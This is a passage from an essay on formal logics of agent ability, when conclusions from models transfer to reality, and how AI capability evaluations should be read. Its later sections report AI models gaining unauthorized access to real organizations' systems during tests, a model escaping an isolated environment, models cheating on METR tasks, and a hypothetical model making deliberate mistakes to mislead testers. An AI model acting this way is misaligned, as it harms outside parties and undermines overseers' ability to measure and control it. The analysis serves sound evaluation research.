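there is a sequence of actions that, from every state where ψ holds, always leads to a state where φ holds.

The agent must choose the whole sequence of actions beforehand. The sequence must work from every state in which ψ is true and for every result an unreliable action may have, and each action must be possible when the agent reaches it.

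Wang gives the example of a symptom with two possible causes. Each cause has its own treatment, and the wrong treatment may kill the patient. A doctor who learned the cause could cure the patient, but a doctor who knows only the symptom doesn't know how to. Someone who buys the winning lottery ticket doesn't know how to win the lottery either. But a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake. One can express this by including "there is sugar" in ψ.

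The table compares three standards for the doors and the tree:

| | Doors | Doors, one with a window | Tree, without *sense* | Tree, with *sense* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Some sequence of actions reaches the goal** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Can** | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Kh** | no | no | no | no |

*Sense* and the window make no difference to Kh, because a sequence fixed beforehand can't depend on what the agent sees. In the tree example, any fixed number of chops is too few for some trees.

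Wang's models describe what the agent knows about its actions, and Wang notes that the agent may be able to do more than it realizes. So even if Kh is proved false, the agent could still achieve φ by luck, by reacting to what it sees, or with an action it doesn't know it has.

### Skill and competence

An agent may fail to carry out a plan even when it has all the relevant information. Nothing is hidden in the river puzzle, so an agent that knows the rules and the starting state has only one situation to consider. Know(φ, s) is therefore true whenever φ is true in s, and Can is true whenever a plan exists. By this definition, a toddler who knew the rules could get everyone across in eleven crossings. In logics of this kind, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which logicians call the problem of *logical omniscience*.

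Lespérance and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing between smart and dumb executors. Take the instructions "look through the window, go through a door, and end up at the treasure." A smart executor looks ahead and works out which door to take. A dumb one picks any door, so it needs instructions that work whatever it picks. But their smart executor is extremely smart. They prove that an agent can achieve a goal exactly if a smart executor knows how to follow this program:

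*As long as you don't know that you have reached the goal, do something.*

As they remark, this makes planning trivial for smart agents, since the same program works for every achievable goal. A smart agent is assumed to be able to find the plan itself.

They also assume that the agent can perform each action whenever its precondition holds. Cholvy and colleagues don't assume this, because their formula for ability also requires competence. They describe competence as know-how that may be inborn or learned, and they enter it as a plain fact.

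A group's competence is also a separate fact from the competence of its members. In their example, agents a and b are competent to lift a door together, which can't be inferred from facts about either agent alone.

The action model can show how abilities combine, but competence in the basic actions has to come from outside it. One could break painting down into actions such as dipping the brush and making a stroke, and derive the competence to paint from these. But somebody would still have to establish that John can make a stroke.

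If the agent is a simple program, though, we can sometimes prove what it will achieve without testing it. For example, we can prove from the instructions of an exhaustive search program that it will find a way across the river if one exists. But this proof needs a description of the agent as well as the boat and the banks, and nobody has such a description of a house painter.

Treating competence as a list of facts also makes it risky to infer that an agent can't do something. The axioms of Cholvy and colleagues give conditions under which an agent is able to act, but none under which it isn't. If nobody has recorded that an agent can paint, the axioms don't prove that it can. Their program then outputs "no", because it is written in Prolog, a programming language that treats whatever it can't prove as false. This is reasonable if the list is complete, but otherwise the program outputs "no"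 both for agents that can't paint and for agents whose ability to paint was never checked.

### Strategies simple enough to use

Another approach is to build the agent's limits into the definition of a strategy. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Natural Strategic Ability*, argue that people are bad at carrying out complicated plans and unlikely to think of them in the first place. They define a *natural strategy* as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition is true. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula

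⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k F goal

is true if the agents in A have a natural strategy of complexity at most k that reaches the goal whatever the others do.

Their main example is a badly programmed ticket machine. If the customer tries to pay before selecting a ticket, or cancels after paying, the machine may end up in an error state. The customer can always get a ticket with these rules:

1. If you have paid, wait.
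2. If you have the ticket, wait.
3. If there is an error, wait.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition counts as one symbol, so the complexity is 5, and no strategy of complexity 4 is enough. An earlier version in the same paper has only three rules, but one of them has a long condition, and its complexity is 13.

The rules can only use the model's descriptions. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano illustrate this with a robber who enters a bank while the bank sets the code of its safe to 0 or 1. A wrong guess sets off the alarm. Once the robber is inside, a simple strategy works, either always trying 0 or always trying 1, depending on the code. But the only description that applies is "inside", which is true in both cases, so the robber has no successful strategy from the start, however large k is. The robber is in much the same position as the agent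 at the two doors, except that the robber lacks a description to tell the two cases apart, while that agent lacks a window.

Natural strategies are more realistic than arbitrary ones, but the model still assumes that the agent never misreads a condition or presses the wrong button. The original version also assumes that the agent has perfect information. *Natural strategic ability under imperfect information* (2019), by the same three researchers, drops this second assumption.

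A bigger problem is that a short strategy may be hard to find. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano say that their limit applies to how complicated a strategy is, not to how hard it is to come up with. So the formula can be true of a customer who would never think of the five rules. The search is also difficult for computers. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) describes a program that checks such formulas, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search for a suitable strategy as the main practical bottleneck.

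The model also needs a value for k. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano support their measure with psychological experiments, in which people often found a concept harder in proportion to the length of its shortest formula. This suggests that it is sensible to count symbols, but it doesn't show how many of them a customer can handle. That limit is itself a kind of competence, and one would have to watch customers to find the number to enter for k.

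Dima and Jamroga object that any fixed limit on a recipe's length is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why a recipe with ten symbols should be usable and one with eleven should not. They propose to look at how the effort grows as the task gets bigger. In their definition, agents have an ability if one program wins every game in a family of games and its running time stays within some limit, such as polynomial time.

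Their example is a machine that makes n cups of coffee. Alice and Bob make n choices between them about whether to request sugar, and Bob makes the last one. The machine counts the requests and computes the Fibonacci number with that index (the Fibonacci numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Bob gets sugar if the number is odd. At least one of any two neighboring Fibonacci numbers is odd, so Bob can always get sugar with the right last choice. The time he needs to compute the number grows exponentially with n if he does it in the most obvious way, but only linearly if he keeps his intermediate results. If he notices that exactly every third Fibonacci number is even, he only has to count the requests.

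Because one program has to win all the games, this definition includes the work of finding a strategy. In the game with the logical formula, the verifier has a quick strategy for every formula that can be true, which is to recite values that make it true. But Dima and Jamroga prove that no single polynomial-time program wins all of these games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They think security analysis should also consider whether there is a separate strategy for each game. An intruder with no general method may still have an efficient attack on the current system, and may prepare a new one after each upgrade.

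Under their definition, no general method can decide whether a program within the limit exists, even for a single agent. The definition requires only that such a program exists, not that the agent has thought of it or knows that it works. Bob therefore has the ability to get sugar in linear time even if he only knows the slow method.

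## When does a conclusion about the model hold in the world?

Four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross a river in a boat for two, but they could all walk over a bridge. The solver in McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* proposes this. When he is told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, and then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When the puzzler tells him the usual solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

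The model leaves out an action, crossing by the bridge, and a precondition, having oars. The missing action may make a goal reachable after all, so it threatens proofs that someone *cannot* do something. It doesn't affect the eleven-crossing plan for three and three, because people who have a plan can ignore the bridge. If there are no oars, that plan fails, so leaving out a precondition threatens proofs that someone *can* do something. The proof that four and four cannot cross still holds, because a lack of oars doesn't make any new crossing possible.

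### Conditions and effects that nobody listed

Nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. We could add to the puzzle that the oars are present, unbroken and fit the rowlocks, but other conditions would still be missing. He suggests that the only way to state the puzzle without gaps might be to write out Amarel's model in English.

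The *ramification problem* is a similar difficulty with effects. An action's direct effects are easy to list, but its indirect effects depend on whatever else is around. Rowing across moves the people in the boat, along with their luggage and the mud on their boots. If a STRIPS operator changed only the people's location, the model would still place the luggage on the bank they had left.

Leaving one effect out of the model can make either a "can" or a "cannot" conclusion wrong. Suppose the boat rides higher in the water once everyone has got out, so that it comes loose and drifts off. If the current takes it back to the left bank, four and four can cross after all, because they need the boat to come back on its own only once. If the current takes it out to sea, three and three can no longer cross.

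Modelers usually make the *closed-world assumption* that whatever the model does not list does not exist or cannot happen. Bylander's planning problems use it twice, since any condition not listed as true at the start is false, and the listed operators are the only ones.

### Circumscription

McCarthy wanted a computer to get from the text of the puzzle to Amarel's model by common sense, as people do. He proposed a rule called *circumscription*, which lets the computer conjecture that the only things with a given property are the ones that must have it if the known facts are true. The puzzle doesn't imply that there is a bridge or a helicopter, so the computer can conjecture that there isn't one.

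A crude version of the rule would also get rid of the oars, because the puzzle doesn't mention them either. McCarthy avoids this by writing the relevant piece of common sense as follows:

*A boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it.*

One then applies circumscription to the things that prevent the use of the boat. The puzzle doesn't imply that any such thing exists, so one concludes that the boat works. This requires treating leaks and "a lack of oars" as things that may or may not exist, which McCarthy expects some philosophers to dislike.

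In ordinary logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, but in circumscription it can. McCarthy's example is the premise "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak." It doesn't contradict anything in the puzzle, but Amarel's model no longer follows if we add it. McCarthy considers this an advantage, since people also change their minds when they hear about a bridge.

Circumscription lets a reader conclude from the text alone that there is no bridge over the river, even if there is one just around the bend. It makes the closed-world assumption explicit and precise but provides no evidence for it. McCarthy says that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life.

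McCarthy doubts that one could instead call a bridge merely improbable. He thinks the whole situation with the cannibals has no sensible probability, so it is hard to make sense of the probability of a bridge in it. He adds that people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of bridges and sea monsters. This second point seems more important for real systems, because one can only assign a probability to an exception one has thought of.

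### Which steps need a counterpart

We can state exactly when a conclusion about reaching a goal carries over from a model to the world. Say that a real situation *w* fits a model state *m* if *m* describes it correctly. The real starting situation has to fit the model's starting state. The two must also agree about the goal, so that whenever *w* fits *m*, either both are goals or neither is. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

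- **"Cannot reach" carries over if every real transition has a counterpart in the model.** Whenever *w* fits *m* and the world can go from *w* to *w′*, the model has a transition from *m* to some *m′* that *w′* fits.
- **"Can reach" carries over if every modelled transition has a real counterpart.** Whenever *w* fits *m* and the model has a transition from *m* to *m′*, the world can go from *w* to some *w′* that fits *m′*.

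Under the condition for "cannot reach", any real route to the goal can be copied into the model step by step, and the copy ends at the model's goal. So if the model has no route to its goal, there is no real route either. The argument for "can reach" is the same with model and world swapped, but in practice it needs less than the full condition, because only the transitions in one successful plan have to be real.

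Computer scientists call this kind of step-by-step copying *simulation*, a notion that goes back to Robin Milner in 1971. Simulation also explains why Amarel could count people instead of tracking each one. Every crossing by particular people corresponds to a crossing described only by counts, and vice versa, so both kinds of conclusion carry over.

This changes if all the missionaries can row but only one of the three cannibals can. Every real crossing still has a counterpart in the model, so a proof that the model has no solution would still show that the group can't get across. But some crossings in the model are no longer possible in reality. The eleven-crossing schedule fails at the eighth crossing, where a cannibal has to row back alone and the only cannibal on the right bank can't row.

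The six can still get across. At the seventh crossing a missionary takes the cannibal who can row to the right bank, and at the eighth a missionary brings another cannibal back. The whole trip takes thirteen crossings. So when a transfer condition fails, the proof no longer supports the claim, but the claim may still be true.

### What an agent can ensure

"Can ensure" is a stronger claim than "can reach", because it requires a strategy and not just a route. The language for such claims, ATL, comes from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. In 1998, together with Moshe Vardi, they worked out when these claims carry over from one system to another. The answer of Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, is a relation called *alternating simulation*. For a group of agents A, a model and the world, it requires the following whenever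 *w* fits *m*:

1. For every choice that A has in *m*,
2. there is a choice that A has in *w*, such that
3. for every situation *w′* that can result from A's choice in *w*,
4. there is a state *m′* that can result from A's choice in *m*, and *w′* fits *m′*.

Alternating simulation can be described as a game between an antagonist and a protagonist. The antagonist picks a move for A in the model, and the protagonist has to find a matching move for A in the world. The antagonist then decides how everyone else responds in the world, and the protagonist has to find a matching response in the model. Alternating simulation holds if the protagonist can keep finding matches forever.

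For a conclusion that A can ensure a result to hold in the world, A's options in the model must also exist in the world, since A can't follow a strategy whose actions don't exist. The model must also include every response other people could really make, because the strategy was only proved to work against the responses in the model. The model must therefore cover all the real outcomes, but it can leave out some of A's real options.

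Alur and colleagues prove that this condition holds if and only if every ATL claim about what A can ensure is true in the second system whenever it is true in the first. The claims may be nested and combined with "and" and "or", but not negated. The two simpler conditions are special cases. If A includes everybody, nobody is left to respond, and the condition reduces to the one for "can reach". If A is empty, there are only responses, and it reduces to the one for "cannot reach".

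One example has two processes. Each controls a variable that starts out false, and may set it to true. In a modified system, the second process controls both variables as long as both are false. The second process can still ensure everything it could in the original system. But the first process can no longer ensure that its own variable becomes true, because the second can keep both variables false forever.

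Alur and colleagues also show that claims may carry over from a model for each of two agents separately, but not for the two acting together. Someone who has checked a model of each robot in a warehouse separately therefore still has to check the robots as a team.

The reverse claim, that A *cannot* ensure something, needs the same condition with model and world swapped. The model must include every option A has in the world, and the responses that defeat A in the model must be possible in the world.

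The table lists which omissions affect which claims. In it, "reach" means that some route exists if everyone cooperates and every uncertain outcome is favorable.

| Left out of the model | Can reach | Cannot reach | Can ensure | Cannot ensure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An action that the agent has** (a bridge) | holds | may fail | holds | may fail |
| **A precondition of the agent's action** (oars) | may fail | holds | may fail | holds |
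| **A possible outcome, or an action of somebody else** (a storm may sink the boat) | holds | may fail | may fail | holds |
| **An effect that always occurs** (the boat drifts off after every landing) | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

A missing effect is the worst case, because the model then includes a transition that doesn't happen and omits the one that does. The table also covers only physical states. If ability requires knowledge, the states have to include what the agent knows. Otherwise the model would omit the difference that *sense* makes to someone felling a tree.

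A program can check alternating simulation between two finite systems in polynomial time, but both systems have to be written down. The check can compare a simple model with a more detailed one, which leaves open whether the detailed model matches the world.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Digital electronics depends on a usually very reliable action model, in which each component outputs 0 or 1 according to the signals that reach it through its connections. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that worked partly in ways that this model does not include.

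Thompson used a chip with cells that software can configure. Each cell computes a logical function of signals from its four neighbors. He took a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which has 1,800 configuration bits, and used a search program to look for a setting that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

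The task would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, and he says the period of the tones is five orders of magnitude longer. He reports that many people thought the task couldn't be done.

The program started with 50 random settings and tried each one on the real chip, playing ten half-second tones and measuring the output. It then produced the next 50 by recombining and randomly changing the better ones. None of the original settings could do the task at all. After about 4,100 rounds, the best setting did it without visible errors. The experiment took two to three weeks.

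Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced all the connections that could lead to the output, which left about half of the circuit. Separately, he fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without harming performance. This left 32 cells, some of which had no connection to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded performance, although no other cell used its value. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

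According to the digital model, cells without a path to the output cannot affect it. Here they did, because the real chip had transitions with no counterpart in the model. Nobody had formally proved that the task was impossible, but anyone who had concluded from the wiring diagram that those cells were irrelevant would have been wrong.

The digital model works so well for ordinary circuits partly because engineers design circuits to fit it. Thompson points out that designers have to avoid many ways of connecting gates that would stop the gates from behaving like logic. His search program had no such restriction and kept any setting that scored well. I think the experiment's most useful lesson is that a closed-world assumption can be false of something an unrestricted search finds, even if it is true of everything people normally build.

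The circuit also depended on conditions that don't appear in a wiring diagram. During the search the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range. At 43 °C its output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5 °C its output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. When Thompson moved the same setting to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another setting in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more rounds of search restored perfect performance. A plan for building the circuit from its diagram alone would still have been unreliable.

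### Verified software with unverified surroundings

Software is a better test of the transfer conditions, because programmers do sometimes write complete proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent between them.

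Each proof takes some things for granted. These include the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do), the tools that check the proof, and the *shim layer*, which is the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote test cases, and ran the programs while deliberately duplicating packets, reordering them and causing disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

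| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Shim layer** | 11 | a duplicated packet makes a Chapar server apply an old update again |
| **Verification tools** | 3 | the tools can accept an incorrect program |
| **Specification** | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| **Distributed protocols** | 0 | |

Most of the shim layer bugs clearly match omissions in the table of claims. The Chapar server sent updates by a method that may lose or duplicate packets, but its algorithm assumed a reliable network, so the model left out a possible outcome. Verdi's developers assumed that the operating system would always deliver a client's request in one piece, and the server crashed when it delivered only part of one. In another case, code derived from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind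 the others. The proof didn't cover memory use, so the model was missing a precondition.

In the specification bugs, by contrast, the proof was correct but established less than a user might expect. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the changed program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about this and that, as they understood it, the guarantee they had proved didn't include such protection. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the protection.

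Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols, which is impressive because protocols are hard to get right. They looked specifically for such mistakes, over more than eight months, and they note that even mature unverified systems have many of them. So the deductions were apparently reliable about what they covered. But the study included only three research prototypes, and they say it is hard to know how many bugs they missed. Antithesis, which sells software testing, draws a similar lesson from Raft, the protocol in Verdi. It says that a formal specification is a great starting point, but that real code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions.

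### A test environment with internet access

In 2026 a false assumption of this kind had consequences outside the laboratory. Anthropic was testing the cybersecurity abilities of its Claude language models in simulated networks. The environments were supposed to have no internet access. If that had been true, the models couldn't have reached anyone's real computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran the evaluation environments, had left internet access open without either company knowing. The AI models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Neither of the two organizations it initially managed to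 reach had noticed anything.

The reasoning from "no internet access" to "no access to real systems" was valid, but the list of available actions wrongly left out internet access. Anthropic thinks carefully checking every internet connection before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The models' instructions also contained the false assumption that they had no internet access. In July Anthropic said the models had acted as they did because they mistook the real systems for part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based on what the models said they believed. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Telling an agent that an action is impossible is therefore a poor substitute for blocking the action.

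Some incidents of this sort involve no omission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given a model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. The testers' list of available actions was correct, so nobody could have deduced from it that the model couldn't reach real systems.

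### Can one check that nothing is missing?

A defender of deduction can reply that these models were careless, and that one can build a *conservative* model instead. To prove that an agent can't reach something, the modeler includes every action that can't be ruled out. Extra actions can make the proof harder to find, but they can't make its conclusion false. To prove that an agent can ensure something, the modeler leaves out any of the agent's actions that are doubtful and includes every outcome that might happen. If someone later finds an omission, the modeler can add it and check the proof again.

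Rechecking a conclusion after the model changes can work well and may take little effort. Suppose we learn that the missionaries and cannibals can also swim across, one at a time, while everybody else stays where they are. The proof that four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross used one sentence: at least three missionaries are on the left bank if the boat is there, and at least two if it is not. A cannibal swimming across doesn't affect this. A missionary can safely swim away from the left bank only if all four are there, because otherwise the bank has equal numbers of each and the missionaries left behind would be outnumbered. Three missionaries then remain, so the sentence is still true and the eight still can't cross.

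However, the proof fails if a missionary and a cannibal can swim side by side. They can leave the left bank together, changing the state from (3, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 1), and the group can get across from there.

Conservative models soon prove nothing. For example, a fully conservative model of a river has to include a bridge, because we can't rule one out by reasoning alone, and with a bridge everyone can cross. Someone has to check the actual river before we can remove the bridge from the model.

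Another option is to change the world to fit the model, for example by blocking the bridge or unplugging the network cable. Digital engineers do something similar, as Thompson describes, when they divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact. This is probably the best version of the reply, because someone who controls the environment doesn't have to discover everything about it. But they still need evidence that the restriction works. Anthropic, for example, believed that its test environments had no internet access, but nobody had checked.

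To check whether a model has left something out, Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing its assumptions directly, especially where verified and unverified parts meet. The components at these boundaries typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' testing tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. However, they designed the tools using these same bugs, so the detection rate for unknown bugs could be different.

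They also propose *negative testing*, which means deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably lacks a requirement. This is a clever way to find omissions, but it won't reveal a problem that neither the specification nor the program deals with, because there is no relevant code to break.

One can also search past records for events that the model excludes, but such a search can miss relevant records. In its July review, Anthropic missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According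 to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is much better evidence than the July review provided, and finding the known incidents again is a sensible test of the method. But there were only four, all from environments built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the search would detect other kinds of incident. An open connection that no model has used yet also wouldn't appear in the records.

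Even a perfect check for open connections would miss a software flaw that nobody knows about. Shortly before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had reported that some of its models got out of an isolated test environment through such a flaw. One can't include an unknown flaw in a list of available actions, and if one assumes that some such flaw exists, one can no longer prove that the environment is isolated.

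A conclusion that an agent can do something is much easier to check than a conclusion that it cannot. If three missionaries and three cannibals actually row the eleven crossings, then the boat had oars and no serious leak, and every other necessary condition was met, including those nobody thought of. No such test can confirm that there is no other way across. Walking a mile along the bank in both directions can rule out a bridge on that stretch, but it can't rule out crossing by helicopter. Each failed attempt is evidence against the ways across that someone tried, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good they were at looking.

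## What does a measured evaluation establish?

Finding a way to make a language model succeed at a task can be hard, because its performance can change with the wording of the question, the examples that come before it and the tools available, and nobody can try every combination. When the model fails, the tester needs a definition of "can" to decide whether it can't do the task or just didn't do it this time.

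### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct judgment may be luck, and if he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. Even if he gets every vase right, he may have memorized their labels, or be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

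The same things happen with language models. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of logical inference. BERT did so largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

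Their definition is a version of the philosophers' "if she tried" condition:

*A model can do a task if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the test questions, it succeeds whenever "aiming at the task" is the best explanation of its output.*

They call this "trying" for convenience, without claiming that the model has intentions. To find out whether a model is trying, one can change its input in two ways:

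- A change that matters to the task should change the output.
- A change that doesn't matter to the task should leave the output the same.

Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it gets this answer by adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the model will still give the right answer, but changing the numbers won't change its output, so the right answer is no evidence that it can add.

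To evaluate a model, the tester runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. For example, if a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers the other ten correctly, its average score is 10%, but all its attempts succeeded. Harding and Sharadin advise caution here, because ten attempts on a narrow range of questions are weak evidence.

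This approach separates how likely a model is to attempt a task from how well its attempts go, while a plain score combines the two. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly doesn't affect how well the attempts go, since the right prompt can get around it and a little further training can undo it.

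### Background conditions and objections

At its core, a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every possible next token. Harding and Sharadin count only this function as the model. They treat the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, any tools and any output filter as background conditions. They regard this division as a convention and accept that very elaborate additions may amount to a new model.

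If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its generic ability to produce them but lack the specific ability to do so in that deployment.

The definition requires only that *some* background conditions bring success, so showing that a model can't do something requires ruling out all of them. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, a tester concludes that a model lacks an ability if no suitable conditions exist, but the tester can only try several. There is no short list of prompts to search, as there is of legal states in the river puzzle.

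Harding and Sharadin discuss several other difficulties:

- The test for trying looks only at behavior, so it can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. It may be necessary to study what happens inside the model.
- For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test has nothing to work with.
- Training might one day work so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would then say that it no longer has the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One can fix this by also requiring that some suitable action is available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.

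Deliberate mistakes can also mislead a tester. Suppose a model works out every sum correctly and then adds one. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so the test above counts it as trying to add and failing every time. "It adds one to the correct sum" explains the answers better, but the tester has to think of that explanation, which is much harder if the mistakes are less regular.

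### From a score to an ability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence for inferring an ability, not a direct measurement of it. They say this inference depends on a theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators never state theirs.

Most evaluations report the percentage of correct answers. This fits *classical test theory*, in which the score on a question is a true score plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero. *Item response theory* treats ability as a hidden quantity θ. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer to question i is

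σ(θ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. Suppose two models each get 73% of their questions right, but the first had questions of difficulty 0 and the second had questions of difficulty 2. Their average scores are the same, but their estimated abilities are 1 and 3.

Other theories describe ability as a set of skills. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. Someone who has both skills may still make a mistake, and someone who lacks one may guess correctly.

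Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open-source language models on eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the two skill-based theories produced different estimates of social reasoning. In one, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor movie recommendations. The other also included world knowledge as a skill, which accounted for many of the errors, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher.

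All of these theories treat errors as random once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson consider that somewhat reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose performance shifts systematically with wording, settings and context. A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and the same few people write them all. If their style doesn't suit a model, adding more questions in that style won't correct the error. Rewording each question several times helps, although nobody knows the full range of ways people would naturally ask it.

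A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one arguably doesn't need a theory of capability. Jo and Wilson accept this use of benchmarks as engineering tools. They are concerned about people reusing the scores to support other claims, as people often do when they say "this model can't do X".

The theory also has to specify what counts as success. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours for the same model behavior, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

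Counting a cheating run as a success raises the estimate, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Harding and Sharadin's definition arguably supports doing neither, because a model that cheats is aiming at a passing score rather than the task. The run therefore shows little about whether the model could have done the task honestly.

### Bringing out the best performance

The usual methods of elicitation, roughly from weakest to strongest, change different parts of what is being tested:

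| Method | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | worked examples, or a request to reason step by step | only the input |
| **Tools and scaffolding** | a calculator, or a program that calls the model repeatedly and checks its outputs | the system, which now includes other programs |
| **More computation** | longer reasoning, or many attempts from which the tester keeps the best | how long the system runs, and how it selects an answer |
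| **Fine-tuning** | further training on demonstrations, or with rewards for good answers | the model's parameters, so strictly speaking this is a different model |

The order is only rough. For example, a fine-tuned model without a calculator may be worse at long multiplication than the original model with one.

Scaffolding can greatly change a model's results. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a system to find security flaws around a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The system also had handmade parts, including rules for spotting suspicious code, a collection of known attacks, and a tool that checks whether an attack crashes the program. The system found all nine planted flaws. Without the handmade parts, the same model found none that could be confirmed by a crash, though it cited the right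 line of code for two.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that evaluators shouldn't credit the model with what the rest of the system contributes. A tester who had seen only the zero result might have made the reverse mistake and said that a model this small was useless for finding flaws, although it would have been useful to anyone who had the rest of the system.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between an agent's performance on a test and the best performance it is capable of. Readers of published evaluations often can't tell how hard the testers tried to close this gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 records of language model evaluation papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in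 general.

Small losses can also compound. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine aspects of the setup each reduce performance to 90% of what it could be. If the losses are independent, performance falls to 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its potential. They note that real losses interact, and that they don't know whether a better setup would change any particular published result.

### Sixty failures

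Suppose a tester runs 60 independent trials and the model fails all of them. If its success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If the success rate were above 4.9%, then 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. So the tester can put the rate below about 4.9% with 95% confidence.

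An upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate may not be low enough. At that rate, someone who tries another 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester used six prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does. Then the sixty runs count as only six independent trials, and the bound on the share of prompts that work is 39%.

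Above all, the bound applies only to the model, tools, time limit and way of choosing prompts that the tester used. These 60 trials put no limit on the success rate with better tools.

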